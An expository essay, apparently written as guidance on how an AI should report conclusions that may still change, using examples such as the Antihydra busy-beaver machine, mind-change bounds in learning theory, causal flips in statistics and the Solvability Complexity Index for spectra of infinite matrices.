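The best-known 6-state Cryptid is Antihydra. Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, explains that researchers can't determine BB(6) without first finding out whether it halts, and that this seems to be beyond any known mathematical technique. Its rules are nevertheless short. At certain moments the tape contains a block of a 1s, then a single 0, then a block of b 1s, and we can write this as A(a, b). Starting from a blank tape, the machine reaches A(0, 4) after 11 steps. From then on, it follows three proved rules:

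- If b is even, a goes up by 2 and b becomes 3b/2 + 2.
- If b is odd and a is at least 1, a goes down by 1 and b becomes (3b + 3)/2.
- If b is odd and a is 0, the machine halts.

In A(0, 4), the second number is even, so the next pair is A(2, 8). Two more even cases give A(4, 14) and A(6, 23). Since 23 is odd, the first number drops by 1, which gives A(5, 36). The sequence continues with A(7, 56), A(9, 86), A(11, 131) and A(10, 198). The machine halts only if the odd cases at some point outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

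Antihydra also shows how observation can miss the halting case. Dos Santos and colleagues describe a first attempt at its rules, fitted only to observed steps, that contained the first two rules but not the third. Those two rules fit the observations perfectly because the simulated run never reaches a pair with a = 0 and b odd. Applied to A(0, 9), however, they give a block of −1 ones. Deliberately starting the machine in that configuration and watching it halt revealed the third rule.

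We can roughly estimate how likely Antihydra is to halt by treating the parity of *b* as an independent fair coin flip at each step. Then *a* rises by 2 or falls by 1 with equal probability, and the machine halts if *a* reaches −1. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* derives the estimate from a recurrence, but there is a shorter derivation.

Let p be the chance that a ever gets to one below its present value. Because a never falls by more than 1 at a time, it can only reach −1 by making a + 1 such drops in succession, which has probability pᵃ⁺¹. To find p, consider the next flip. Half the time, a drops by 1 at once. The other half, it rises by 2 and then has to make three drops, which has probability p³. So

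p = ½ + ½p³, or equivalently (p − 1)(p² + p − 1) = 0.

The only solutions between 0 and 1 are p = 1 and p = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. The second is the correct one, because p = 1 would mean that a is certain to fall below every level, whereas a gains ½ per flip on average and so drifts upwards. The chance of ever halting from first number a is therefore about 0.618ᵃ⁺¹.

The formula gives a chance of 62% at A(0, 4) and less than 1% at A(9, 86). Researchers have applied the rules 2³⁸ times, or about 275 billion. At that point a is greater than 2³⁷, so the formula gives a chance of less than about 2.9 × 10⁻²⁸⁷²³⁰⁴²⁵⁶⁵.

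This figure is a heuristic. Antihydra is deterministic, so the starting pair A(0, 4) fixes every later parity. Nobody has proved that the parities behave like coin flips, and the wiki links the question to long-standing open problems about the powers of 3/2. The current value of a favours the assumption, because it is above 2³⁷, the average that coin flips would give by now. But Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad probabilistic models can predict certain halting for machines that provably never halt. The figure also leaves out the chance that the model is wrong, which is surely far greater than 1 in 10 to the power of 28 billion. So the estimate is a good reason to expect that Antihydra runs forever, but nobody should quote the exponent as a measure of how certain that is.

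### A poor and a good report on Antihydra

Suppose a user asks an AI whether Antihydra halts, and it replies:

> Antihydra never halts. It has already run for an astronomical number of steps, and the probability that it will ever stop is less than 1 in 10²⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The first sentence presents a conjecture as a fact. The second is true up to the comma, but then gives the probability without the assumption it depends on.

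Observing that Antihydra has not halted after N steps proves that its run is longer than N steps, and this bound is as permanent as the ones for BB(6). N is also very large here, because each rule multiplies b by about 1.5. After 2³⁸ rules, b has around 48 billion digits, and the number of underlying machine steps has around 97 billion digits.

Even so, running for N steps without halting does not show that the machine never halts. That would require N to be at least BB(6), and N is far below even the known lower bound on BB(6). The 6-state record holder would also still be running after N steps, but it eventually halts.

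A long run can be good statistical evidence that a machine picked at random never halts. Of the 5-state machines in the Coq proof that were still running after 4,100 steps, only about 1 in 730,000 ever halts. But we know that frequency only because researchers have settled every machine on the list, which they haven't done for six states. Researchers also didn't pick Antihydra at random. They noticed it because the methods that had settled almost all the other machines failed on it.

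A good report gives the user the bound, the expectation and the assumption behind it:

Nobody knows whether Antihydra halts. It has not halted in the first 2³⁸ applications of its proved rules, so if it ever halts, it halts later than that. It probably runs forever. If the parities in its rules behaved like fair coin flips, the chance that it ever halts would be less than 1 in 10²⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, but nobody has proved that they do.

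## Reporting conclusions that may be reversed

Suppose five programs are running, and a user asks whether the number that will ever halt is odd. One procedure is to run all five side by side and answer according to how many have halted so far. The answer starts as "even", because none has halted, and changes each time a program halts. Each program can halt only once, so the answer changes at most five times and eventually settles on the right one.

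Suppose A, C and D have halted. The current answer is "odd", and it can change at most twice more, once if B halts and once if E halts. If exactly one of them halts, "odd" is wrong. If both halt, the answer changes to "even" and then back to "odd", which is correct. Unlike a lower bound on BB(6), which can only rise, this answer can flip in either direction. It will remain true that at least three programs halt and that at most two changes remain.

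The report should include the number of possible remaining changes because "odd" alone doesn't indicate how much could still change. The answer would also be "odd" if three programs out of a thousand had halted, with up to 997 changes remaining, or if all five had halted, with none remaining. Readers can also use the number to see what further work could achieve. A proof that B never halts would reduce it from two to one, and a proof for both B and E would make "odd" final.

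No procedure that always ends up with the right answer can guarantee fewer than five changes for every set of five programs. Someone who has the procedure's code can write five programs that each run it on all five. The first halts once the procedure answers "even", the second halts once it then switches to "odd", and so on. If the procedure fails to switch, no further program halts and its answer stays wrong, so it must change its answer at least five times to be right about these programs.

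### Bounds that appear only after the first evidence

For some questions, no fixed number of changes is enough for every input, but a limit can be set after seeing some of the evidence. Luo and Schulte give an example in *Mind Change Efficient Learning* that amounts to this game. Someone picks a whole number and reads out all the whole numbers from there upwards, in any order, and the listener has to identify the smallest. The natural guess is the smallest number read so far. Before the first number is read, nobody can set a limit on how often the guess will change. If the first number is 5, at most five changes remain, because the guess can only fall to 4, 3, 2, 1 or 0.

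Learning theorists can bound how often a learner will change its mind even before it can name a number. They do this with *ordinals*, which extend the whole numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. In *Inductive Inference and Constructive Ordinals* (Ambainis, 1997), the bound is a counter that the learner has to lower before each mind change. A counter at ω can drop to any whole number, however large, but after that it can only drop to smaller whole numbers. A bound of ω therefore means that the learner can't name a number yet but must name one by its first mind change.

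Larger ordinals let the learner wait longer before fixing a limit on its changes. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* explains ω·2 as a finite counter that the learner may reset once. The learner names a number of changes, uses them up, and then names a second and final number. With ω², the learner can also wait until its first change to say how many resets there will be. No ordinal counter can go down forever, so the number of changes is always finite.

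An AI can state such a bound in ordinary words. In the earlier example, where a user asks for the shortest program that prints a file, no single bound covers all files. But once the AI has a program of 812 characters, every later answer must be shorter, so it can tell the user that its answer will change at most 812 more times. *Means-Ends Epistemology* (Schulte, 2001) mentions methods that announce a bound with each conjecture and revise it as evidence comes in, which is a good pattern for an AI's reports too.

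### Learning a language from examples

Some questions have no bound on mind changes, not even an ordinal one. The best-known examples come from the model of language learning that Gold published in 1967. In this model, a language is a set of sentences. The learner receives an endless sequence that contains every sentence of the language at least once and no other sentences, and it guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if its guesses settle on the right language, whatever the order of the sentences. It learns a class of languages if it succeeds on every language in the class.

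The class of all finite languages is learnable in the limit. The learner guesses that the language consists of exactly the sentences it has received, and once every sentence has appeared, the guess stays correct. But we can always force any successful learner to change its guess again by repeating the old sentences until it guesses exactly that set, and then adding a new one. A counter that goes down with each change would have to decrease forever, which is impossible even if its values are ordinals.

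Adding a single infinite language makes the class unlearnable. Let the infinite language consist of the strings a, aa, aaa and so on. The proof, which Johnson (2004) sets out in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, builds a sequence that defeats any given learner:

1. Present "a" over and over until the learner guesses the language {a}. If it never does, it fails on that language.
2. Present "a" and "aa" until it guesses {a, aa}. If it never does, it fails on that one.
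3. Continue in the same way with "aaa", "aaaa" and so on.

If the learner passes every step, the sequence contains every string of the infinite language, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it fails to learn that language.

People often misread this theorem. Johnson criticises writers who took it to show that complicated grammar makes a language unlearnable. The proof doesn't depend on the grammar of any sentence, and any single language can be learned by a learner that always guesses it. The difficulty comes from how the languages in the class overlap. If no two of them shared a sentence, the first sentence would identify the language. The theorem also applies to learners with biases. For instance, a learner might switch from a larger language to a smaller one after 1,000 sentences that all belong to the smaller one, but it would still fail on some language in the class.

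Negative examples help because they can refute a guess that is too broad. Gold also considered an *informant*, which, according to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, tells the learner whether each string is in the language. The learner can guess the infinite language until it receives a string of a's labeled "not in the language", and then guess the set of strings labeled "in the language" so far. If the language is infinite, the first guess is right and never changes. If it is finite, the learner eventually receives a negative example and every sentence in the language, after which its guess is right and stops changing.

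Lu (2026) proves a more general result in *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference*. Suppose the true hypothesis is on a list, and the learner predicts each label with the first hypothesis that agrees with all the labels so far. The learner then makes only finitely many errors, for the same reason as the earlier method that works through a list of refutable claims. Conversely, if the possible inputs can be listed and some learner always makes only finitely many errors, the hypotheses can be listed.

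The same difference between positive and negative examples matters in ordinary requests as well as in detecting a language model's errors from examples. Suppose a user supplies 400 usernames that a website accepted and asks for the rule. The AI might guess "letters and digits, up to 20 characters", which may fit all of them. If the real rule is stricter, no accepted username will ever contradict that guess. The AI should therefore report that it had no rejected usernames, and that a single rejected username that fits its rule would prove the rule wrong.

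### Eleven swans

The swan problem also has no bound on mind changes. Suppose the rule that switches at more than 70% starts by conjecturing that all but finitely many swans are black ("black" for short), and the first eleven swans are one black, then three white, then seven black.

| Swans seen | Black | White | Share against the conjecture | Conjecture afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | black |
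| 3 | 1 | 2 | 67% | black |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 75% | white (first change) |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 70% | white |
| 11 | 8 | 3 | 73% | black (second change) |

At the tenth swan the black share is exactly 70%, not more than 70%, so the switch can't happen until the eleventh.

An AI can't report how many changes remain here, because a long enough run of the other colour would always force another one. However, it can calculate the earliest point at which the next change could happen. With eight black swans so far, the white share can't exceed 70% until there are 19 white ones, which would take 16 more white swans in a row and bring the total to 27. So it would be misleading to say after 26 swans that the conjecture "has been stable for the last 15", because the rule could not have switched during that time, whatever colour the swans were. In general, the number of swans has to grow by a factor of more than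 7/3 between one change and the next.

The number of past changes also depends on the rule. With a threshold of 90%, the conjecture would never have changed from "black". But a higher threshold also delays the correction of a wrong conjecture. If every swan after the first had been white, the 70% rule would have switched at the fourth swan and the 90% rule only at the eleventh. A report that gives the number of past changes should therefore also name the rule.

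### Avoiding needless retractions

A method that is guaranteed to settle on the truth eventually can conjecture almost anything today. Among methods with this guarantee, Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte prefer those that make the fewest retractions in the worst case. Replacing a conjecture with another counts as a retraction, and so does withdrawing it without a replacement. The guarantee is still needed, because a method that never conjectures anything has nothing to retract.

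Schulte illustrates this with a search for a new particle, assuming that some experiment will eventually detect the particle if it exists. A physicist who conjectures "it doesn't exist" until a detection changes her mind at most once. One who starts with "it exists" has to switch to "it doesn't exist" at some point if the experiments keep finding nothing, since otherwise she might be wrong forever. A later detection would make her change her mind a second time. She could have avoided the first change by not positing the particle before anyone had detected it.

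This is an argument for preferring simple hypotheses, given a suitable definition of "simple". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks hypotheses by repeatedly removing those that finite evidence could establish. If the question is how many of the five programs will halt, watching them run can at first establish only "all five". Once that hypothesis is removed, four halted programs would establish "exactly four", and so on down to "none", which is removed last and counts as the simplest. Five rounds of removal come before it, and the best method also needs five changes of conclusion in the worst case.

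It is a theorem that a method minimizes its worst-case number of changes only if, whenever it commits itself, it picks the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. After three programs have halted, the simplest hypothesis is "exactly three". If several hypotheses are equally simple, the method has to wait. The theorem doesn't assume that the world is simple. The encyclopedia entry credits Kelly with a comparison to two routes that both reach the same town, a straight highway and a winding back road with more turns.

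Avoiding retractions can conflict with reaching the right answer quickly. Schulte's *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry* (2001) shows this with a riddle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and the only rival to "all emeralds are green" is that those examined from a certain date on will be blue. An inquirer who waits for that date never has to retract anything. One who conjectures "all green" immediately may have to retract once, but is right from the start if all emeralds are green. Waiting is attractive if the date is next week, but much less so if it is twenty years away.

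Critics commonly object that none of this gives a probability that the present conjecture is true, and for reporting purposes they are right. Suppose the current answer is "odd", B and E are still running, and their chances of halting are independent. If each has a 10% chance, "odd" is right with probability 82%. If B has a 90% chance and E a 10% chance, the figure is 18%. The answer can change at most twice in either case. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2012), in *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification*, accept that for typical statistical questions nothing limits the chance of error at a given sample size. Needing few retractions is a reason to choose a method, but an AI shouldn't present it as evidence for the method's current answer.

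### Causal conclusions that can flip repeatedly

Suppose X and Y are correlated in survey data, and we want to know which causes the other. The correlation alone can't settle this, but a third variable Z sometimes can. If Z is correlated with X but not with Y, and there are no hidden common causes, the usual inference is that Z and Y both cause X. If X caused Y, Z would be correlated with Y too. But a larger sample may reveal a faint correlation between Z and Y. The inference then fails, and the rest of the data may suggest that X causes Y.

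Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove that no method can rule out such reversals if its chance of being right approaches 100% as the sample grows. Whatever causal direction the method infers now, the truth could be such that the method very probably infers that direction at one sample size, the opposite at a larger one, and so on. There can be as many flips as there are variables that so far seem unconnected to the rest. This can happen even when X has a very strong effect on Y. The theorem covers two standard kinds of model: linear models with normally distributed noise, and models whose variables take finitely many values.

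The idea behind the proof is easier to see with a simpler question, whether an average is exactly 0. If it is, a method that tends to the truth will, at some sample size, answer "yes" with, say, 99% probability. Now suppose the average is not 0 but extremely close to it. Samples of that size look almost the same, so the method still answers "yes" almost 99% of the time. That answer is now wrong, so the method has to switch at some larger size. The causal proof repeats this step many times. Each step adds a link too weak to notice at first, which reverses the arrow between X and Y once the sample is large enough.

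In simulations, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson tested four published algorithms on networks in which X causes Y, using 100 samples at each of many sample sizes. On the first network, three of the algorithms switched with high probability from the true direction to the false one as the samples grew. The fourth, GES, withdrew the true direction there but reached the false one reliably only after small changes to the network's parameters. Two algorithms, PC and FCI, also made an avoidable retraction at around 10,000 observations. About a third of the time, PC's statistical tests missed a dependence, and PC then inferred that X causes Y although the opposite fitted the data just as simply. The inference was true, but the data did not yet support it, and PC withdrew it with larger samples.

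These results show that flips are possible, but not how often they happen in real research, because the simulated networks were built to produce them. Stronger assumptions can rule out flips. A randomised experiment also avoids the problem, because if a large trial finds no effect, any effect it missed is probably small. An AI that reports "X causes Y" from observational data should give the sample size and the assumptions, and add that a correlation too weak to detect in this sample could reverse the inferred causal direction.

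### Hypotheses that a test can get right in the end

Leshem (2026), in *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, studies tests that use independent measurements of a random quantity to decide whether its true average belongs to some set A of fractions. The paper determines exactly for which sets A a computable test can make only finitely many errors.

The test builds on a 1973 procedure by Thomas Cover, which uses a fixed list of all fractions. At each stage, the procedure picks the first fraction on the list that lies within a margin of error of the sample average. The margin shrinks, but slowly enough that from some point on it always includes the true average. If the true average is a fraction, all the fractions before it on the list eventually fall outside the margin, and the procedure settles on the true average with probability 1.

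It remains to find out whether that fraction belongs to A. Leshem proves that a computable test with finitely many errors for every fractional average exists if and only if membership in A is limit-computable. If it is, the test can run Cover's procedure and the guesses about membership side by side. Conversely, suppose there is such a test, and feed it the constant data 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and so on. Its answers are then successive guesses about whether 1/3 is in A, and they settle on the truth. The same goes for every other fraction, so membership is limit-computable. (If the true average is not a fraction, the test eventually answers "no", except possibly for a set of averages with total length zero.)

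For example, let A contain the nth fraction on the list if and only if program n halts. A computable test exists, but its current answer can change because new measurements may point to a different fraction or because a program may halt. A report should mention both of these unrelated reasons. If A instead contains the nth fraction if and only if program n halts on every input, membership is no longer limit-computable, and no computable test works, however much data it receives.

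### Announcing a change of answer

A user who has acted on an answer needs to know when it changes. The AI should report the old answer, the new one and the event that caused the change, and should update the number of changes that remain.

The AI should also avoid calling the old answer wrong unless something has refuted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Konstantin Genin and Kelly that distinguishes two kinds of change, from a false answer to a true one and from a true answer to a false one. An AI often can't tell at the time which kind has happened. If E halts after A, C and D, the answer switches from "odd" to "even", but the AI knows only that "odd" is no longer the current answer. If B halts later, "odd" was right after all.

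If an AI reports that its answer will change at most twice more, a change within that bound isn't an error, because the report allowed for it. But if the answer changes a third time, either the AI's reasoning or its software contains a mistake. The same is true if the AI has to raise a bound that it had reported as certain. In both cases it should issue a correction and say which of its earlier statements was false.

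For the five programs, a report after E has halted could read:

> The current answer is "even". I reported "odd" at step 10,000,000, but program E halted at step 14,205,118. A, C, D and E have now halted, and each changed the answer. It can change only once more, to "odd", if B halts. B is still running after 20 million steps. A proof that B never halts would make "even" final, but I have not looked for one.

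## Reporting answers that need several limits, one inside another

The answer about the five programs settles after at most five changes. For the question "Does this code halt on every input?", no procedure makes guesses that settle on the right answer for every program. An AI can still reach the answer in principle by taking one limit inside another, but it can then report much less at any finite stage.

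The question is easier to study as one about a stream of zeros and ones. Suppose we run the code on the first input and write a 0 after every step. When the code halts, we write a 1 and start on the second input, and so on. If the code never halts on some input, only zeros follow. So the code halts on every input if and only if the stream contains infinitely many ones.

### Two limits for one stream

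Let G(n, m) be 1 if the first m terms of the stream contain at least n ones, and 0 otherwise. Anyone can compute it by counting.

First keep n fixed and let m grow. G(n, m) starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 if the nth one turns up, so its limit is 1 exactly if the stream contains at least n ones. Then let n grow. If the stream contains infinitely many ones, the inner limit is 1 for every n, and the outer limit is 1 too. If it contains exactly 37, the inner limit is 1 up to n = 37 and 0 from n = 38 onwards, so the outer limit is 0. In symbols, the answer is

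lim (n → ∞) lim (m → ∞) G(n, m),

where the limit in m comes first.

This is a *tower of algorithms*, a procedure with several indices whose answer comes from taking limits one after another in a fixed order. Its *height* is the number of limits, here two. *Can Everything Be Computed?* (Ben-Artzi, Hansen and colleagues, 2015) defines the *Solvability Complexity Index* (SCI) of a problem as the least height of any tower that solves it. Only the bottom level, here G, has to be computable from a finite part of the input. The inner limits need not be, and here they are not, because no finite part of a stream can show that the stream has fewer than 38 ones.

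Ben-Artzi and colleagues prove that this problem has index exactly two. One limit is not enough, for the same reason as in the swan example when both colours may keep appearing forever. Each time a procedure outputs "no", we can feed it another 1 and then zeros until it outputs "no" again. The resulting stream contains infinitely many ones, but the procedure never settles on "yes". This argument assumes only that each output depends on finitely many terms, so more computing power would not help.

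Schubert (1974) studied nested limits in *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem*. The problem is to find the shortest program that fits a description, which may be an endless list of inputs and outputs. One limit is enough to find the shortest program for a single finite file. With an endless list, even checking one candidate program takes two limits, because the program has to halt with the right output for every input in the list. Schubert found that most such searches are uncomputable but no harder than deciding whether a given program fits a description.

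### What 37 ones in 1,000 terms establish

Suppose an AI has read 1,000 terms and found 37 ones. Then G(37, 1000) = 1, and G(37, t) will stay 1 for every later t. The positions of the 37 ones prove that the stream contains at least 37, so the inner limit is settled for n = 37 and for every smaller n.

For n = 38, G(38, 1000) = 0 is only the current answer. It will switch to 1 if another 1 appears, and no finite number of further 0s can rule that out. The same is true for every larger n.

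The full question stays open however many terms have been read, because the answer is "no" if only zeros follow and "yes" if only ones follow. A longer run may raise the certified count from 37 to 40,000, but a stream with exactly 40,000 ones could begin with the same terms. It would therefore be a mistake to report a rising count as progress towards a final "yes", or a long run of zeros as progress towards a final "no".

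If the stream came from the code in the opening question, the AI can report that the code has halted on the first 37 inputs and has not yet halted on the 38th.

### Why the order of the limits matters

Taking the limits in the wrong order, with m fixed while n grows, gives the answer "no" for every stream, even one that consists entirely of ones. The first m terms contain at most m ones, so G(n, m) is 0 whenever n > m, and the inner limit is 0 for every m.

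Raising both indices together can also fail. G(n, n) is 1 only if the first n terms are all ones. For the stream 0, 1, 1, 1, … it is always 0, although the stream contains infinitely many ones.

Raising m faster than n only changes which streams the schedule gets wrong. If m = n² and the ones are at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the first 49 terms contain six ones. So G(7, 49) = 0, and G(n, n²) stays at 0 for all larger n. Any schedule fixed in advance fails this way on streams whose ones are rare enough.

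For each stream with infinitely many ones, some schedule works, such as letting m be the position of the nth one. But to find that position, the AI has to wait for the nth one, which may never come. Ben-Artzi and colleagues prove more generally that if a problem needs two or more limits, no algorithm can choose the indices from the input so that the tower's outputs converge to the right answer for every input. If one could, those outputs would solve the problem in a single limit.

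### The spectrum of an infinite matrix

The best-known results about towers concern the *spectrum* of an infinite matrix, which generalizes the eigenvalues of a finite one. The eigenvalues of a finite square matrix A are the numbers λ for which A − λI has no inverse, where I is the identity matrix. The spectrum of an infinite matrix is the set of numbers with this same property, and it can include whole intervals. For example, the spectrum of the matrix with 1s directly above and below the diagonal and 0s everywhere else is the interval from −2 to 2. In quantum mechanics, the spectrum gives the energies a system can have.

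An algorithm can read only finitely many entries of an infinite matrix before each output. The usual approach is to compute the eigenvalues of larger and larger top-left corners, and this can go wrong even for a very simple matrix. Place 10 × 10 blocks along the diagonal, each with 1s in its own four corners and 0s elsewhere. Each block has the eigenvalues 0 and 2, and so the spectrum consists of 0 and 2. The 1,000 × 1,000 corner gives exactly these two values. But the 1,001 × 1,001 corner cuts a block and contains only its first 1, which adds a false eigenvalue of 1. The false value appears for nine out of every ten corner sizes, so it can look quite stable. (Finding out whether such false values can occur is harder still, as Colbrook (2019), in *On the Computation of Geometric Features of Spectra of Linear Operators*, proves.)

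Ben-Artzi and colleagues determined how many limits it takes to compute the spectrum for several classes of bounded matrices. A matrix is *bounded* if it never lengthens a vector by more than some fixed factor. A matrix is *self-adjoint* if it equals its conjugate transpose, which for real entries means it is symmetric. A matrix is *tridiagonal* if all its non-zero entries are on the diagonal or directly next to it.

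| What is known about the infinite matrix | Limits needed for the spectrum |
|---|---|
| Only that it is bounded | 3 |
| It is self-adjoint | 2 |
| How quickly its entries fade away from the diagonal | 2 |
| It is self-adjoint and tridiagonal | 1 |

The blocks also show why one limit is not enough for self-adjoint matrices in general. If a one-limit algorithm existed, we could give it a matrix with a 1 in the top-left corner and 0s elsewhere. The spectrum is {0, 1}, so at some stage the output must contain a point close to 1. By then, the algorithm has read only finitely many entries, so we can complete the block by placing its other three 1s in rows and columns that the algorithm has not reached. This replaces the eigenvalue 1 with 0 and 2. We then start a new block with another single 1, wait until the output again contains a point close to 1, complete that block, and repeat. The finished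 matrix has the spectrum {0, 2}, but the algorithm has output a point close to 1 infinitely often, so its output doesn't converge to the spectrum.

Nobody can do this with a tridiagonal matrix, because the missing 1s would be too far from the diagonal.

For general matrices, Ben-Artzi and colleagues start with a question about an infinite table of zeros and ones that takes three limits to answer. They translate the table into a matrix whose spectrum either contains ½ or stays well away from it, depending on the answer. An algorithm that could find the spectrum of any matrix in two limits would therefore answer the question in two limits, which is impossible.

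Some questions about a spectrum take more limits to answer than the spectrum takes to compute. For a self-adjoint diagonal matrix, the spectrum can be computed in one limit, but deciding whether it contains 0 takes two. Suppose the diagonal entries read so far are 1, ½, ¼ and so on down to 1/1024. An AI can report as final that the spectrum has a point within 1/1024 of 0, but whether it contains 0 depends on whether later entries come arbitrarily close to 0. Colbrook and Hansen show that deciding whether there is a gap between the lowest point of the spectrum and the next also requires two limits, even for diagonal matrices. Colbrook proves that deciding whether the spectrum has measure zero (roughly, a total length of zero) takes three limits for diagonal matrices and four for self-adjoint matrices in general.

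### Three indices and what each one does

A method from the same 2015 work uses three indices, m, n and k, to test whether a number λ is in the spectrum of a matrix A. For simplicity, suppose A is self-adjoint and λ is real. Let s(m, n) be the smallest length that the first n coordinates of (A − λI)x can have when x has length 1 and is zero beyond its first m coordinates. A finite calculation gives s(m, n), and the test returns "yes" if it is less than 1/k.

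The number λ is in the spectrum exactly if A − λI can make vectors of length 1 arbitrarily short. So the limits go in this order:

1. Let n grow, so that the calculation takes in all of each result.
2. Let m grow, so that it allows more and more vectors.
3. Let k grow, so that "short" comes to mean "arbitrarily short".

(The published method also rounds the lengths, to make sure that all the limits exist.)

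s(m, n) can only increase as n grows and can only decrease as m grows, so at a finite stage it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the value the AI is trying to find. This is weaker than the stream case, where every count was at least a permanent lower bound.

Taking the limit in m first would be useless. Once m is larger than n, there are more unknowns than equations, so some vector of length 1 gives a result whose first n coordinates are all 0. Then s(m, n) is 0, and the test returns "yes" for every λ.

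### Why no algorithm can tell how close it is

An AI that takes the limits in the right order still can't always tell when its output is within, say, a millionth of the answer. Ben-Artzi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this for every problem in a class that needs two or more limits.

If a problem needs at least two limits, no algorithm can take any input and any positive whole number j and find indices at which the tower's output is within 1/j of the true answer. If there were such an algorithm, we could run it for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each time output the tower's value at the indices it found. These outputs would converge to the true answer in a single limit, which is impossible for a problem that needs at least two.

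The proof holds whatever operations the algorithm may use, as long as it reads only a finite amount of the input before each output. For a yes/no question, an answer is close enough only if it is right, so there is no general test for when the current answer is correct. Even a problem that needs only one limit may not allow error control, as in the earlier example of diagonal matrices.

No method can determine how close its output is to the solution for every input in the class, but this can sometimes be determined for a single input. For example, if the stream is 0, 1, 0, 1, … and the AI has the code that produces it, a one-line proof shows that the stream contains infinitely many ones. Ben-Artzi and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can ever know how close they are to the solution is therefore too strong for a single input.

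### How extra structure removes a limit

A limit is unnecessary when we know enough about the input to determine how far the limit's index has to go. In a tridiagonal matrix, the first m columns have no non-zero entries below row m + 1, so setting n = m + 1 includes everything the first limit would. If we know how fast the entries decay away from the diagonal, we can also choose a finite n, but the part left out is small instead of zero.

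Self-adjointness removes a different limit. If A is self-adjoint and A − λI shrinks some vector of length 1 to length 0.01, then the spectrum has a point within 0.01 of λ. For other matrices, A − λI can shrink a vector of length 1 to a length close to 0 even though λ is far from the spectrum. Ruling out these false positives takes a third limit, unless there is a known bound on how far λ can be from the spectrum.

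Knowing more about the stream can also reduce the number of limits. Suppose its documentation guarantees that there are never more than a million zeros between consecutive ones. A longer run of zeros would then prove that no more ones are coming, so the question of whether there are infinitely many needs only one limit. If the documentation instead guarantees that the stream repeats from the start with a period of at most 500, the 37 ones in the first 1,000 terms prove that there are infinitely many, and the AI can report "yes" as final.

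If the AI relied on the repeating pattern and the documentation was wrong, its "yes" may be false even though it counted correctly. The AI should therefore report where the assumption came from, so that the user can check it.

### The index depends on the model of computation

The term "tower of algorithms" comes from Peter Doyle and Curtis McMullen's 1989 work on the quintic, the general equation of degree five. Newton's method applies one rule repeatedly to find a root, but for some equations it fails from a whole range of starting points. Stephen Smale asked whether any single rule of this type works for nearly all polynomials and starting points, and McMullen proved that one exists only up to degree three. Doyle and McMullen then solved degrees four and five by chaining several such rules, so that the limit of one feeds into the next, and showed that no such chain works from degree six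 onwards.

Several limits are needed here because the method is restricted to rules of this type. As Ben-Artzi and colleagues point out, this doesn't rule out error control by other means, and standard numerical methods find the roots of a quintic to any accuracy. An AI that refused to give an error bound because "the quintic needs several limits" would misapply the theorem.

Sorg's broader criticism, in *Foundational Analysis of the Solvability Complexity Index* (2026), is that a height means little until one has specified how the algorithm reads its input and what it may do with it. In the most permissive version of the theory, the bottom level of a tower may apply any function, even an uncomputable one, to the finitely many values it reads. Suppose the AI receives the code that generates the stream, encoded as a single number, instead of the terms one by one. It can then read the whole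 input at once, and some function maps that number to the right answer. The height drops from two to zero, although nobody could carry out the calculation. If the bottom level may apply only computable functions, the problem needs two limits again.

Sorg shows that it would go too far to repair this by requiring every inner limit to be computable from finitely many readings. Every positive height would then collapse to one, because the values that the outermost limit runs through would already be a one-limit procedure.

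Sorg proposes that a single procedure must produce all the bottom-level values, since it also isn't enough for each value to be computable separately. For each n, some program prints the correct answers to the halting problem for the first n programs, because that list is finite, but no single program prints the right list for every n. The function G meets this requirement, since the same short program computes it for every n and m.

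The criticism affects the two halves of the spectral results differently. The proofs that fewer limits are not enough allow any operation, so they still hold under stricter rules, provided that the algorithm reads the matrix entry by entry. The methods that achieve three, two or one limits assume exact arithmetic, including exact tests of whether two numbers are equal, which a program with only decimal approximations can't always carry out. Sorg also proves that, for infinite tables of zeros and ones read one entry at a time, there are problems of every finite height even in the most permissive version. So the index is informative once the report says how the AI reads the input and which operations it uses.

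### A report with three indices

Suppose a user supplies a function that returns any entry of an infinite self-adjoint matrix, and asks whether 0 is in the spectrum. The AI runs the three-index test and gets s(500, 5000) = 0.004. It could report:

> I don't know whether 0 is in the spectrum. My test currently gives "yes", but this could change. The test used vectors with m = 500 coordinates, the first n = 5,000 rows of the matrix and a threshold of 1/k with k = 100. The shortest result had length 0.004, which is below the threshold of 0.01. A larger n could raise this length and a larger m could lower it, so it is not a bound. The correct answer is the limit as n grows, then m, then k. Taking the limits in another order, or raising all three together, can give a wrong answer. I relied on your statement that the matrix is self-adjoint and assumed that your function returns exact values. I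 assumed nothing about the entries below row 5,000. If you can confirm that the first 500 columns contain only zeros there, my calculation proves that the spectrum has a point within 0.004 of 0, but not that 0 itself is in the spectrum.

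## When a procedure may stop: stability, error flags and certificates

A user who asks whether a program ever stops will usually want to know whether the AI's answer is final. The AI might call it final on five grounds, from weakest to strongest: the answer has stopped changing, it passes fresh tests, the solver reports success, a known rate of convergence bounds the error, or there is a certificate. No stopping rule works for every limit-computable question, so the AI has to check which of these grounds it has and claim only what they support.

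### An answer that has stopped changing

Stopping on stability is common in machine learning. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) studies language models that train themselves in repeated rounds, and one of its rules stops training once accuracy on held-out questions has not improved for two rounds. In *RetireOPD* (2026), a student model learns from a teacher model. Training drops the teacher when the two models have stopped getting closer, provided the student succeeds often enough compared with the teacher.

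Such rules are reasonable for deciding when to end a training run, because stopping too early sacrifices only some performance. They are much weaker grounds for telling someone that an answer is correct. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* also measures how often its rule would stop at the same round if the data were resampled. This is a good test of whether the rule reacts to noise, but a rule could pass it by stopping at the same wrong round every time.

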